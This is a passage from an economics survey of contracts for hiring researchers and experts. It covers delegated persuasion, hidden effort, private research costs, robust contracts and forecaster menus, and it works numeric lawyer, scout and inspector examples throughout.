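Sometimes the client wants the research to influence someone else. In *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion*, Youmbi Fotso, Chen and Zhu (2026) study a client that hires an intermediary, such as a credit rating agency, to inform a receiver. The intermediary can choose any experiment, and the receiver always sees the true result. The client can make pay depend only on what the receiver then does.

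Suppose the lawyer's file goes to an investor who funds lawsuits, and the client pays the lawyer 0.25 if the investor agrees to fund this one. The prior is 1/2. If the investor requires a probability of at least 3/4, the lawyer runs exactly the balanced experiment. But if the investor requires only 0.6, no fee will make the lawyer continue to 3/4, because going past 0.6 takes more work and adds nothing to the lawyer's pay. With a fee of 0.25, the lawyer stops when the probability reaches 0.1 or 0.6. A higher fee lowers the 0.1 but leaves the 0.6 unchanged.

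This may suit a client that just wants the money and only needs to barely convince the investor, but not anyone who wants the investor to choose well. An investor whose belief is 0.6 is indifferent between funding and refusing, and would have refused without the research, so the research is worth nothing to the investor.

The lawyer's own interest in the decision can overcome this limit. Youmbi Fotso and colleagues show that a flat fee secures the research the principal wants if the intermediary gains the same amount as the principal from every result, apart from a constant. A flat fee is generally not enough if the intermediary has the same preferences but less at stake. For example, if the balanced experiment is ideal for the client, a lawyer with half the client's stakes will stop at 3/8 or 5/8.

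In the model, a principal who can induce an experiment pays the intermediary the value of its outside option plus the research cost, minus whatever the decision is worth to the intermediary. The intermediary earns no rent because the model allows fines and lets it refuse only at the start. If payments could not fall below zero, the lawyer facing the investor who requires 3/4 would receive 0.125 on average for research that costs 0.0625.

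Their intermediary is also risk-neutral. If the lawyer in that example had square-root utility, the risk would cost the client 0.016.

### Scouts and the players a club signs

When the principal makes the decision, pay can depend on what it decides. Whitmeyer and Zhang observe that headhunters often earn a share of the salary of each worker the client hires, and that baseball scouts earn bonuses when players they recommended make it to a team. One scout they quote had a word-of-mouth deal that paid $5,000 for each player the team drafted or signed and did not already have information on. A team usually examines a recommended player itself before signing. Its impressions are private, but everyone can see whether it signs the player.

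A bonus for signings motivates research only if the club sometimes overrules the scout. Suppose a scout runs the balanced experiment on a player, and the club then holds a trial that good players pass 70% of the time and bad players 30% of the time. The club signs anyone who is more likely good than bad. If the scout reports a 3/4 probability that the player is good and the player fails the trial, the probability falls to 0.56, so the club signs him. If the scout reports 1/4 and the player passes, the probability rises to 0.44, so the club does not. The decision always follows the report, so paying for the decision is no better than paying for the report alone. Whitmeyer and Zhang use an argument of this kind to show that some experiments are impossible to induce.

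Now suppose the club signs only players with a probability of at least 0.6. It follows the result of its own trial after an encouraging report, and rejects the player after a discouraging one whatever the trial shows. The cheapest contract in which pay is never negative gives the scout 2.5 for recommending a player the club signs, nothing for recommending one it rejects, and 1.25 for advising against a player. The fee for discouraging reports is high because the club cannot make it depend on how good the player is.

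The next table gives the price of the balanced experiment from a risk-neutral agent whose payments cannot fall below zero. It also gives the cost of risk for an agent with square-root utility who has to stay and whose outside option keeps every payment positive.

| Pay depends on the report and | Price with a floor | Cost of risk |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.375 | 0.047 |
| The result of the trial | 0.75 | 0.375 |
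| The club's decision | 1.375 | 0.766 |

Fines bring the price back to the first best if the scout is risk-neutral and cannot leave midway. A club that could base pay on the truth could set one payment freely in each state, and use both to stop the scout from leaving. Here it can only raise or lower all payments together, so a scout who is allowed to leave keeps a rent of 0.0625. Whitmeyer and Zhang find that in this situation the agent earns a rent except by coincidence, even if the agent is risk-neutral and not protected by limited liability.

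The contract can also distort the club's decision. Suppose a good player is worth 3 to the club and a bad one costs it 4.5, so it signs a player only if the probability that he is good is at least 0.6. After an encouraging report and a successful trial, that probability is 0.875, and signing is worth 2.06. But the club owes the scout 2.5 more if it signs than if it rejects, so it rejects the player even though the report and the trial were both favourable. A scout who foresees this will not do the research. Fines do not help, because they leave the difference of 2.5 unchanged. The contract works only if a good player is worth at least 3.6 and a bad one costs 1.5 times as much.

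### The same words from less work

Bizzotto, Perez-Richet and Vigier (2020) also note in *Information Design with Agency* that a principal may be tempted to change its decision in order to pay the agent less. In their main model, pay depends on the message that the agent's procedure produces. The agent can adopt a new procedure designed by the principal, at a cost, or keep a familiar one at no cost. Both procedures use the same language, such as grades from A to F. The agent cannot invent a message, but a reader who sees an A does not know which procedure produced it. If the new procedure could use a grade that the old one never gave, the principal could pay for that grade.

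The cheapest contract for a risk-neutral agent who cannot pay fines rewards a single message. If that message has probability p under the new procedure and φ under the old one, then

payment for the message = cost of switching ÷ (p − φ)

In their example, a municipality hires a consultant to advise a ministry on whether to build a transport project. The municipality always wants to build, while the ministry builds only if the project is at least 50% likely to be worthwhile. The consultant's old procedure recommends building half the time. Suppose the prior probability that the project is worthwhile is 0.2, and switching to a new study costs the consultant 1. The municipality's favourite study would move the ministry's probability to either 0 or 1/2, and so recommend building 40% of the time. The municipality has to pay the consultant for recommending against building, because the new study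 gives that advice 60% of the time and the old procedure only 50%. The payment is 1 ÷ (0.6 − 0.5) = 10 each time the consultant gives that advice, or 6 on average.

A fully revealing study would recommend against building 80% of the time. The municipality could pay only 3.3 for that recommendation, or 2.7 on average, because the new study would be easier to tell from the old one. Bizzotto and colleagues find that as the cost of switching rises, the municipality moves from its favourite study to a fully revealing one, so the ministry benefits from the municipality's trouble with its consultant.

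They describe limited liability as key to this trade-off. If fines were possible, the municipality could pay the consultant 5 for "do not build" and collect 5 for "build". A consultant who kept the old procedure would earn nothing on average, while one who switched would earn 1, exactly the cost of switching. The trade-off would return if the consultant were risk-averse. With square-root utility and a switching cost of 1 util, the risk costs the municipality 24 under its favourite study but only 1.8 under the revealing one.

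Bizzotto, Perez-Richet and Vigier (2021), in *Communication via Third Parties*, apply the same idea to pay that depends on a receiver's action. A political organisation hires a public relations company before a referendum with two outcomes, L and R, each equally likely to be the better one. The organisation and the median voter agree on which outcome is better in each state, so the organisation would like to reveal the truth. But voters would then choose each outcome half the time, just as they do if the company does nothing, so no payment based on the outcome can motivate the company. The organisation has to run a campaign that leads voters to choose R too often. In the paper, the organisation gains 3 from R when R is better and 2 from L when L is better. If the company's work costs 0.04, the best campaign leads voters to choose R 60% of the time, including in a fifth of the cases where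 L is better.

### Paying an inspector for bad news

Chade and Kovrijnykh (2016), in *Delegated information acquisition with moral hazard*, study an agent who chooses how hard to work on a given test. Their main example is a home inspector. The buyer can verify whether the house passed the inspection, but a roof leak may not become apparent for years, so pay cannot depend on the house's quality. The buyer and inspector are risk-neutral, and pay cannot fall below zero.

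A careless inspector can report a pass without going up to the roof, and that report looks the same as one from an inspector who went up. An idle lawyer, by contrast, has nothing to show when the file can be verified.

Suppose a careless inspector passes half of all houses, while a careful one passes 80% of good houses and 20% of bad ones. Care costs the inspector 1. The buyer can encourage care only by paying more for the verdict that care makes more common, and which verdict that is depends on the share of houses that are good.

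| Share of good houses | Pass rate with care | Verdict that earns the bonus | Bonus | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38% | Fail | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 50% | None works | – | – |
| 60% | 56% | Pass | 16.7 | 9.3 |
| 90% | 74% | Pass | 4.2 | 3.1 |

If half the houses are good, care changes which houses pass but not how many, so a contract that bases pay only on the verdict cannot reward care. This is also when an inspection would be most valuable to a buyer who would gain as much from a good house as they would lose from a bad one. If the buyer could also make pay depend on the true quality, a bonus of 3.3 for a correct verdict would be enough to motivate care, and the expected pay would be 2.7.

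Chade and Kovrijnykh show that the share of good houses at which the bonus should switch between a passed and a failed inspection depends on whether the inspector's care matters more for good houses or bad ones. If care only helps to detect bad houses, the buyer should pay for a failed inspection whatever the share of good houses. They also find that a buyer who cannot observe the inspector's effort settles for less of it, and hires an inspector in fewer situations, than a buyer who can.

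Fines would remove the inspector's rent in the other rows of the table, but they would not help if half the houses are good, because a careful and a careless inspector would pay them equally often. A risk-averse inspector would also need compensation for the risk of a bonus that grows without limit as the share of good houses approaches one half.

A buyer who keeps looking until they find a house can delay the inspector's reward. In Chade and Kovrijnykh's version with repeated inspections, the buyer pays the inspector only when they buy a house. When the contract should reward bad news, each house that fails inspection raises what the inspector can expect to receive later. The buyer may also commit in advance to rejecting, with some probability, a house that passes inspection and is worth buying.

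## What changes when only the agent knows how costly research is?

In the contracts so far, the client knew what every search would cost the lawyer, but in practice clients often don't know this. A lawyer who has handled similar claims knows which documents to request, while another has to read everything, and both have reason to tell the client that the work is difficult.

Private costs are the main subject of Yoder's paper. To isolate their effect, suppose the client can now observe the experiment and pay for it directly. There are two states, the researcher is risk-neutral and results are verifiable. Each researcher has a cost *multiplier*, so an experiment that costs C under the common formula costs that researcher the multiplier times C. The client knows the formula and how common each multiplier is, but only the researcher knows their own multiplier, which they learn before signing.

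The calculations for the lawyer are this report's own. They use the quadratic cost and an outside option of zero.

### A cheap lawyer can pose as an expensive one

Suppose the prior is 1/2 and the client earns 1 from a right decision and nothing from a wrong one. Half of all lawyers have a multiplier of 1.25 and half have a multiplier of 2. A search whose results lie a distance d on either side of 1/2 raises the client's chance of being right by d, and costs the lawyer the multiplier times d². If the client knew the multiplier, it would choose

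d = 1 ÷ (2 × multiplier)

The low-cost lawyer would then search until the probability reached 0.1 or 0.9, for a fee of 0.2. The high-cost lawyer would run the balanced experiment, which ends at 0.25 or 0.75, for a fee of 0.125.

If the client offers both jobs at those fees and lets the lawyer choose, every lawyer takes the smaller job. A low-cost lawyer would only break even on the larger job, but can do the smaller one, the balanced experiment, for 0.078 and keep the remaining 0.047 of the fee. Watching the lawyer does not help, because the lawyer does exactly the work the client ordered.

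The client can deal with this by paying low-cost lawyers 0.047 more for the larger job. It can also make the smaller job less tempting by asking for less research in it. A low-cost lawyer who takes the high-cost lawyer's job gains the difference between the two multipliers times d², or 0.75d², so the larger job must give that lawyer at least as much rent. Asking high-cost lawyers for more research therefore raises both their own fee and the rent of low-cost lawyers.

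High-cost lawyers have no wish to pose as low-cost ones. Even at a fee of 0.247, the larger job would cost them 0.32.

### The best menu

Half the time, the client faces a high-cost lawyer and gains d − 2d² from the smaller job. The other half of the time, it faces a low-cost lawyer and pays 0.75d² in rent because the smaller job exists. Its average gain from offering that job is therefore half of

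d − 2.75d²

This is what the client would maximise if it knew it was dealing with a lawyer whose multiplier was 2.75. Yoder calls this adjusted multiplier the *virtual type*. For any number of types, it equals

own multiplier + (share of cheaper types ÷ share of this type) × (gap to the next cheaper multiplier)

The type with the lowest research cost has no type below it, so its virtual multiplier equals its true one. The client leaves the larger job unchanged and reduces the smaller one until its results are 0.318 and 0.682.

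| | Low-cost lawyer | High-cost lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| True multiplier | 1.25 | 2 |
| Virtual multiplier | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| First-best results | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Results under the best menu | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.318 and 0.682 |
| Cost of the research | 0.2 | 0.066 |
| Fee | 0.225 | 0.066 |
| Rent | 0.025 | 0 |
| Client's net gain | 0.175 | 0.116 |

The client gains 0.145 on average, compared with 0.1625 if it knew each lawyer's multiplier. Of the 0.017 difference, the low-cost lawyers collect 0.012 as rent, and the other 0.005 is lost because the high-cost lawyers do too little research. The client would gain 0.139 if it kept both experiments at their first-best size and paid the larger rent, and 0.125 if it offered only the balanced experiment, at a fee of 0.125.

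Neither risk aversion nor limited liability contributes to this loss. Each fee is fixed once the lawyer has picked a job, so the lawyer bears no risk, and neither fee is negative.

The distortion grows with the share of low-cost lawyers, because more of them collect the rent. If nine in ten lawyers have the low multiplier, the virtual multiplier of the others rises to 8.75, and the client asks them only for a search that ends at 0.443 or 0.557.

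Sometimes the client stops buying from high-cost lawyers altogether. Suppose the prior is 0.2 and the two multipliers are 1.25 and 1.5, again equally likely. The best search by a low-cost lawyer is the lopsided experiment. The best search by a high-cost lawyer ends with a belief of 1/6 or 5/6. Including it would add 0.0017 to the client's profit but give each low-cost lawyer a rent of 0.0053. The client therefore does better to offer only the lopsided experiment, at the low-cost lawyer's cost, and not hire high-cost lawyers.

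### Less information for everyone

Yoder proves (Theorem 1) that, with two states, there is always a best menu in which researchers with lower costs run more informative experiments and no experiment has more than two possible results. One experiment is more informative than another, in the statistician David Blackwell's sense, if it is at least as useful for every decision that anyone might face. Equivalently, adding noise to the results of the first would produce the second.

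Theorem 2 compares this menu with the first-best, which is what the client would order if it knew every multiplier. The lowest-cost type's research is as informative as in the first-best. Every other type runs an experiment that is less informative than its first-best experiment or equally informative. In the example, swapping "strong" and "weak" about 14% of the time in the high-cost lawyer's first-best file would reproduce the file under the menu. An investor who funds a lawsuit only if the claim is at least 70% likely to be sound could have used the first-best file but can never use the one produced under the menu.

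The low-cost lawyer's results must lie at or beyond the high-cost lawyer's on both sides, so the low-cost lawyer can't learn more in one direction and less in the other. To prove this, suppose the client's best order for the low-cost lawyer included stopping at 0.6, which lies between the high-cost lawyer's results of 0.318 and 0.682. At the high-cost lawyer's virtual multiplier of 2.75, it is worth carrying on from 0.6 until the probability reaches one of those two results, since otherwise the client would have ordered the high-cost lawyer to stop at 0.6. The same extra work costs less at a multiplier of 1.25, so the client would want the low-cost lawyer to carry on too.

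If some types are rare, virtual multipliers may not rise in the same order as actual ones. Suppose 45% of lawyers have a multiplier of 1.25, 5% have 1.6 and 50% have 2. The middle type's virtual multiplier is then 4.75, higher than the most expensive type's 2.4. A client that followed these numbers would ask the middle lawyers for less research than the most expensive ones, but no set of fees can make them choose that way. Yoder shows that the client should give such neighbouring types the same job, based on an average of their virtual multipliers. Here the average is about 2.6, and both types run a search that ends at 0.309 or 0.691. The cheapest type always keeps its own job.

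The theory also depends on what makes a researcher better. If better researchers could run more kinds of experiment, but each experiment cost them the same as it cost anyone else, the client could pay that common cost and leave them no rent, so a skilled lawyer would gain nothing by taking an easier job.

Yoder applies the model to the US government's contracts with Moderna and Novavax for trials of their COVID-19 vaccines. Both contracts specified details of the trial design, paid a fixed fee and reimbursed the costs the government could observe. Moderna had never run a phase 3 trial and Novavax had run only two, so the government could learn little about their other costs from past work. In negotiations, Moderna resisted parts of the proposed design as too burdensome. A company would do this if its hidden costs were high, or if its costs were low and it hoped for an easier trial at the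 same fee. Neither contract included a menu, so Yoder has to treat the bargaining as the screening.

### More than two states

With two states, beliefs lie on a line, and the low-cost researcher's results are always more informative than the high-cost researcher's if they lie outside them on both sides. With three states, beliefs fill a triangle, so the low-cost researcher's results can lie outside the high-cost researcher's without surrounding them, and then they need not be more informative.

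*Contracting with heterogeneous researchers* (Wang, 2025) extends Yoder's model to any finite number of states. Researchers with lower costs still run costlier experiments, but these are not always more informative. The menu of contracts works as before because the researcher's rent depends only on the cost of the research.

An earlier version, *Contracting with Heterogeneous Researchers* (Wang, 2023), gives an example with three equally likely states and the entropy cost. If each state is a different supplier being at fault, the client's payoffs are as follows.

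| | First at fault | Second at fault | Third at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Action B | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Action C | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The multiplier is 2 or 2.25 with equal probability, so the high-cost researcher's virtual multiplier is 2.5. Each researcher's experiment has three possible results, and the most frequent one leads the client to choose action C.

| Most frequent result | First at fault | Second at fault | Third at fault | How often |
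|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost researcher | 0.414 | 0.107 | 0.479 | 57% |
| High-cost researcher | 0.363 | 0.148 | 0.490 | 52% |

The low-cost researcher does more work, removing 0.22 units of entropy on average compared with the high-cost researcher's 0.13, and does more to clear the second supplier. A client considering action C cares mainly about whether the second supplier is at fault, because C pays 5 if either of the other two is. But the extra work also shifts suspicion towards the first supplier and slightly away from the third. Someone who would act only if the third supplier were at least 48.5% likely to be at fault could use the high-cost researcher's file about half the time, but could never use the low-cost researcher's.

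Theorem 2's conclusion that private costs leave everyone worse informed therefore applies only when there are two states. If the client knew the high-cost researcher's multiplier, it would order an experiment that never puts a probability above 0.486 on the third supplier. Under the menu, that probability can reach 0.490, so a few outsiders gain from the distortion.

### When the lawyer learns the cost

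The lawyer in Yoder's model earns a rent because they know the multiplier before signing. Suppose instead that neither side knows whether the case will be easy until after signing, and the lawyer cannot then back out. The client can offer the two first-best jobs for 0.223 and 0.102. The lawyer gains 0.023 if the case is easy and loses 0.023 if it is hard, and the client gets its full first-best profit of 0.1625. As in the contracts for hidden choice, this requires a lawyer who doesn't mind the risk and has no right to leave.

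In *Contracting for Information* (Wang, 2026), the researcher also signs before learning the multiplier but may refuse to work at a loss after learning it. The researcher can first make a hidden investment, such as building a database, that makes a low multiplier more likely. This adds a little moral hazard even though the client can observe the experiment.

Suppose the lawyer can spend 0.02 on software that raises the chance of having the multiplier of 1.25 from 50% to 90%. Under the menu above, low-cost lawyers earn a rent of 0.025, so the software adds only 0.01 to the lawyer's expected income. The client has to raise the rent to 0.05 to make the software worth buying. A low-cost lawyer earning that rent would not switch to the smaller job even if the client expanded it to the full balanced experiment, so the client no longer needs to shrink it. Both types then run their first-best experiments,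 and the client nets 0.1475 instead of 0.145.

The software is worth up to 0.03 to the two parties together, but the client will pay for it only if it costs less than about 0.021, because part of the gain goes to the lawyer as rent. Wang proves that, with two types, the client may encourage too little investment but never too much. With three types, the client may encourage an investment that costs more than it saves. The need to reward investment can also mean that the best experiment has more possible results than there are states.

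### Judging a contract by its worst case

Yoder's menu requires the client to know every multiplier a lawyer might have. The low-cost lawyer in the example is indifferent between the two jobs. If that lawyer's multiplier were 1.3 instead of 1.25, the larger job would bring 0.017 and the smaller one 0.023, so every lawyer would choose the smaller job. The client could prevent this by paying slightly more for the larger job, but only if it knew roughly how wrong its estimates might be.

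Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, points out that optimal contracts in traditional models often depend on details that a real designer would struggle to know. Contracts in use are usually simpler, such as a fixed share of output. Carroll surveys models in which the designer does not assign probabilities to every uncertainty and looks for a contract that does well even in the worst case.

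*Robust Incentives for Effort* (Carroll, 2013) uses a simple calculation to show that paying the agent a fixed share of output can guarantee the principal a minimum average profit. Suppose the principal knows that the agent can produce 90 on average at a cost of 10, but the agent may also have options the principal doesn't know about. If the agent receives a third of the output, the known option is worth 30 − 10 = 20 to the agent. The agent will choose another option only if it is worth at least 20, so the agent's average pay will be at least 20 in any case. The principal keeps twice what it pays, so it gets at least 40 on average.

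Carroll (2019), in *Robust incentives for information acquisition*, applies this reasoning to research. The principal knows some of the experiments the expert can run and what they cost, but the expert may have others. The principal can observe neither the experiment nor the result, so pay, which cannot fall below zero, depends on the expert's report and the state.

The client that gains or loses 3 by suing has a prior of 1/2 and learns the truth even about claims it drops. All it knows about the lawyer's research is that the lawyer can run the balanced experiment for 0.0625. Among contracts that pay the lawyer a share of the client's payoff, plus just enough to keep pay from going negative, the one with the best guarantee uses a share of 1/6. The lawyer then receives 0.5 for a right decision and nothing for a wrong one.

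If the balanced experiment is the lawyer's only option, the client nets 0.375. In the worst case, the lawyer can also run a free search that ends at 3/8 or 5/8. This search is as profitable for the lawyer as the balanced experiment but much less useful to the client, who then nets 0.0625.

A client that felt sure the lawyer had no other options could pay only 0.25 for a right decision and net 0.5625. But if the lawyer also had a free search that revealed almost nothing, the lawyer would choose it, and the client would lose about 0.125. (The smaller prize isn't worse in every case. If the lawyer had the free search that ends at 3/8 or 5/8, the client would net 0.219 with the smaller prize, compared with 0.0625 under the contract that has the better guarantee.)

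When the principal has more than two possible decisions, she may get the best guarantee by paying the expert as if some of those decisions were unavailable. Carroll calls this a *restricted-investment contract*. The expert names the best decision overall and the best one from a shorter list. The principal follows the first recommendation but pays the expert a share of what the second would have earned.

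A shorter list helps because pay cannot fall below a floor. Suppose the client could also bring an aggressive lawsuit that gains 3.3 if the claim is sound and loses 10 if it is unsound. A lawyer with a 1/6 share of that lawsuit would owe 1.67 after losing it, so the client would have to add 1.67 to the pay for every report whenever the claim was unsound. Leaving the aggressive lawsuit off the list reduces this addition to 0.5, which saves the client 0.58 on average. The client can still bring the aggressive lawsuit when the lawyer recommends it, but the lawyer earns nothing extra for finding the near-certain evidence that would justify it.

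Carroll and Yoder both study a risk-neutral agent whose abilities the principal doesn't fully know, but they make very different assumptions about what the principal does know.

| | Yoder | Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Run any experiment | Run some known experiments and perhaps others |
| What the principal does not know | The agent's cost multiplier | Which other experiments exist, and their costs |
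| What pay depends on | The experiment | The report and the state |
| How the principal judges a contract | By its average profit over the types | By its lowest possible profit |

The two models suit different clients. An insurer that has hired hundreds of lawyers for similar claims has a good idea of how their costs vary, and would give up profit by preparing for options that lawyers rarely have. A company facing its first patent dispute may have no basis for estimating the probabilities that Yoder's menu requires. Carroll's guarantee gives such a company some protection, but it makes no use of anything the company does know about which surprises are likely.

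A client without probabilities can also judge contracts by *regret*, the gap between its profit and what it could have earned at the first best. *Incentivizing Information Acquisition with Worst-Case Guarantees* (2020) uses this standard instead of the worst case. Paying each expert a fixed share of the profits limits how large the gap can become.

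## Does hiding the experiment add to the loss from private costs?

In the last section, the client could see which search the lawyer ran and pay for it directly. A client who sees only the result must set a fee for each posterior, and a lawyer can then combine results from different jobs. But hiding the experiment costs the client nothing extra if there are two states, results are verifiable, and the lawyer is risk-neutral and can pay fines.

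In the two-type example, the prior is 1/2 and the lawyer's multiplier is 1.25 or 2. Under the best menu, the low-cost lawyer receives 0.225 for a search ending at 0.1 or 0.9, and the high-cost lawyer receives 0.066 for one ending at 0.318 or 0.682. If the client instead pays those amounts for the results rather than for the search, a lawyer could aim for 0.1 on one side and 0.682 on the other, a search that is not on the menu.

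The calculations for the lawyer are again this report's own and use the quadratic cost and an outside option of zero. The table shows each lawyer's gain from a result, which is the fee minus the part of the research cost assigned to that result.

| Result | Fee | Gain, low-cost lawyer | Gain, high-cost lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.318 or 0.682 | 0.066 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.025 | −0.095 |
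| 0.5 (no research) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any other | 0 | Below 0 | Below 0 |

A high-cost lawyer who mixes 0.1 with 0.682 ends at 0.1 about 31% of the time and loses 0.030 on average. The low-cost lawyer gains 0.025 from every paid result, so no mixture earns more than the agreed search, though some earn the same. The client can break this tie by adding 0.001 to the fee for 0.1 and 0.9. Otherwise, it pays each lawyer what it paid when it could see the experiment.

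### Building the fee schedule

Paying the same fee for both results of a job works here because the two results are equally far from the prior. Suppose instead that the prior is 0.2, and the client wants the low-cost lawyer to run the lopsided experiment and the high-cost lawyer to run a smaller search that ends at 0.15 or 0.6. If the client could see the experiment, it would pay 0.1025 for the larger job and 0.04 for the smaller one.

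If the client pays those fees for the results, with a large fine for any other result, both lawyers combine 0.1 with 0.6. They get the better-paid thin file this way without having to continue to 0.9. The high-cost lawyer earns 0.01 instead of nothing, and the low-cost lawyer earns 0.04 instead of 0.015. The fine does not deter them, because both results are on the client's list.

Yoder solves this problem with a schedule that starts at the prior and works outwards. Up to the high-cost lawyer's results, the client reimburses research at that lawyer's rate. Beyond them, it reimburses at the low-cost lawyer's rate and adds a straight line, chosen so that the low-cost lawyer is indifferent between the two jobs. In this example the fees are

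from 0.15 to 0.6: 2 × c(p)

below 0.15 or above 0.6: 1.25 × c(p) + 0.015 + 0.2625 × (p − 0.2)

| Result | Fee | Gain, low-cost lawyer | Gain, high-cost lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | −0.011 | −0.019 |
| 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.320 | 0.120 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.199 | −0.169 |

The low-cost lawyer's four gains lie on a straight line that passes through 0.015 at the prior, so the lawyer earns 0.015 on average from any combination of these results. The high-cost lawyer breaks even on the smaller job and loses by going further in either direction. The average fees are still 0.04 and 0.1025. With more types, the client repeats the second step for each lower-cost type in turn.

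Under Yoder's Theorem 3, this method works whenever there are two states, each experiment has at most two results, and lower-cost types run more informative experiments. The client could not buy the same research for less with a contract based on the experiment itself. The best menu with observable experiments has these properties, so the client can achieve the same outcome by paying for results. Economists already knew of a similar equivalence for agents who choose a single quantity, but an experiment has several possible results, and the client sees only one of them.

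When the experiment is hidden, the client may have to pay more to get a higher-cost type to run one with three or more results. Yoder's schedule can still induce the research, but it gives the type with the next lower cost a larger rent than a menu of observable experiments would. This could matter in Wang's model of hidden investment, where the best experiment may need more results than there are states. Wang describes the client's profits in that model as an upper bound on what the client could earn if it could not contract on the experiment.

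### Why cheaper researchers must learn more

By Theorem 4, payment by result cannot work if a lower-cost type is meant to run an experiment that isn't more informative than the higher-cost type's. Suppose the prior is again 1/2, and the client wants the high-cost lawyer to end with a belief of 0.318 or 0.682 and the low-cost lawyer to end with a belief of 0.1 or 0.6. If the experiments were observable, fees of 0.066 and 0.075 would achieve this.

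With payment by result, the fees must make it worthwhile for a high-cost lawyer who has reached 0.6 to continue to 0.318 or 0.682. The extra work costs that lawyer 0.046, so it must raise the average fee by at least that much. The same work costs the low-cost lawyer only 0.029, so that lawyer won't stop at 0.6 either. This restriction adds no loss in Yoder's setting, because the best menu already meets it.

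Yoder uses Theorem 3 to interpret contingency fees, which pay a lawyer according to the amount the client recovers. In 2018 the state of Georgia hired outside lawyers on this basis to investigate and sue companies in the prescription opioid market. If the case always settles, and stronger evidence always brings a larger settlement, the settlement reveals the posterior. A fee based on the settlement can then achieve anything that a fee based on the investigation's result can.

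A fixed-percentage contingency fee, the kind people usually have in mind, may give the lawyer no incentive to investigate. If the settlement is proportional to the probability that the claim is sound, its average is the same whatever the lawyer investigates, because the posteriors average to the prior. To create an incentive, the fee has to rise faster than the settlement in at least part of the range. Yoder allows for this and notes that contingency fees are often nonlinear in practice.

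### More than two states

With three states, the client may want experiments that are not ranked by informativeness, and Theorem 4 is no longer enough to determine whether payment by result can work. Wang gives a condition that determines this for experiments with as many results as states.

Suppose there are two types. The cost c(p) is now a curved surface over the triangle of possible beliefs, and the high-cost researcher's three results pick out three points on it. A flat plane passes through those points. Wang proves that payment by result can match the best menu if and only if c(p) is on or above this plane at each of the low-cost researcher's results. (With more types, the condition compares c(p) with weighted averages of several planes.)

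The condition comes from the high-cost researcher's temptation to aim for the other researcher's results. To keep the low-cost researcher's rent at its minimum, the client must pay for each of that researcher's results

low multiplier × c(p) + (high multiplier − low multiplier) × height of the plane at p

After paying for the research, the high-cost researcher therefore gains the difference between the multipliers times the amount by which the plane exceeds c(p). If the plane exceeds c(p) at any of these results, the high-cost researcher can profit by including that result in their own search.

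The three-supplier example in the last section, with multipliers of 2 and 2.25, meets the condition even though neither experiment is more informative than the other. At the low-cost researcher's most frequent result, c(p) is 0.142 and the plane's height is 0.051. The client can pay 0.297 for that result.

The condition always holds if all results of the same experiment have the same cost, which is also the property that allowed a fixed wage under limited liability. In that case the plane is level, and the low-cost researcher's results lie above it because that researcher runs the costlier experiment.

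Wang also constructs a pair of experiments that fails, without deriving them from a client's decision problem. Suppose again that one of three suppliers is at fault. Each experiment may almost prove that the second supplier is at fault, almost prove that the third is, or almost clear the second and leave the other two in doubt. The low-cost researcher's experiment costs more overall (0.447 against 0.383, before applying the multipliers), mainly because it separates the first and third suppliers better when doubt remains. But when it points to the third supplier, it stops at 98.3% certainty, while the high-cost researcher's experiment stops at 99.9%. The cost of the 98.3% result is 0.633, and the plane is at 0.665, so the high-cost researcher would gain by stopping there too.

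### Asking researchers to declare their costs

The client can avoid this problem by asking researchers to declare their type before they start. Under Wang's contract, a researcher who declares low costs receives a fixed fee for any result of the low-cost job and pays a large fine for any other result. Researchers can no longer mix results from different jobs, because each declaration has its own list of accepted results.

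Wang proves that this can reproduce any menu that would work with observable experiments, with any number of states, provided no experiment has redundant results. With two states, for example, a search that could end at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.9 has a redundant result. If every result paid the same, the lawyer could leave one out and still run a valid experiment at a lower cost.

Wang compares the declaration to the budget that applicants submit with a research proposal. A funder that sees only results can use the budget to decide which results it will pay for. The comparison is loose, since real funders rarely fine researchers for a surprising finding.

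Declaring a type would also help a risk-averse lawyer, whom neither Wang nor Yoder considers. In the lopsided example, Yoder's schedule pays the low-cost lawyer 0.001 or 0.811. The client can tilt all the fees, as it did under the single wage, until the high-cost lawyer always receives 0.04, but the low-cost lawyer then receives 0.071 or 0.321. The client cannot remove the risk from both jobs by tilting the fees. With a declaration and fines, it can pay each lawyer a fixed fee.

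### When the client has only the lawyer's word

Theorem 3 also requires verifiable results. If the client has only the lawyer's report and learns the truth later, it has to offer each job as a bet. Hiding the experiment then adds to the loss, even if the lawyer is risk-neutral and can pay fines.

In the first example, with a prior of 1/2, the high-cost lawyer needs to earn 0.727 more for a right opinion than for a wrong one. A low-cost lawyer who accepts that bet continues past 0.318 or 0.682 to 0.209 or 0.791, because research costs them less. They gain 0.040, compared with 0.025 when the client could check the result. The client responds by asking the high-cost lawyer for even less research, ending at 0.344 or 0.656. The client's average profit falls from 0.145 to 0.139.

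Osband studied this combination in 1989. A forecaster estimates the average of an uncertain quantity and can buy extra precision at a constant cost per unit. The client cannot verify the precision or its cost, and wants to minimise its payments plus its losses from inaccurate forecasts. *Optimal Incentive Contracts for Experts* (Köhler, 2004) summarises the solution. If the client knows the forecaster's cost, it sells the forecaster the whole project. If the cost is private, it sells only a fraction, which reduces the forecaster's rent but also weakens the incentive to be precise.

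According to *Contracts for acquiring information*, Osband was mainly interested in whether to offer forecasters a menu of contracts or make them compete. He found that menus tend to be much less valuable than competition.

An example, also calculated for this report, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the client loses the square of the forecast error, and precision is one divided by the average squared error. A unit of precision costs the forecaster either 1 or 4, with equal probability. The client pays a fixed fee and makes the forecaster bear a share of the loss.

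| Arrangement | Client's expected total cost |
|---|---|
| One forecaster, one contract | 3.87 |
| One forecaster, a menu of two contracts | 3.83 |
| Two forecasters bidding for one contract | 3.50 |
| One forecaster whose cost the client knows | 3.00 |

The menu saves little because both types must still be willing to take part, and the low-cost forecaster can still take the other contract and choose a different precision. In the auction, the winner bears the whole loss and receives the fee that the loser asked for, so a low-cost forecaster earns a rent only when the rival has high costs.

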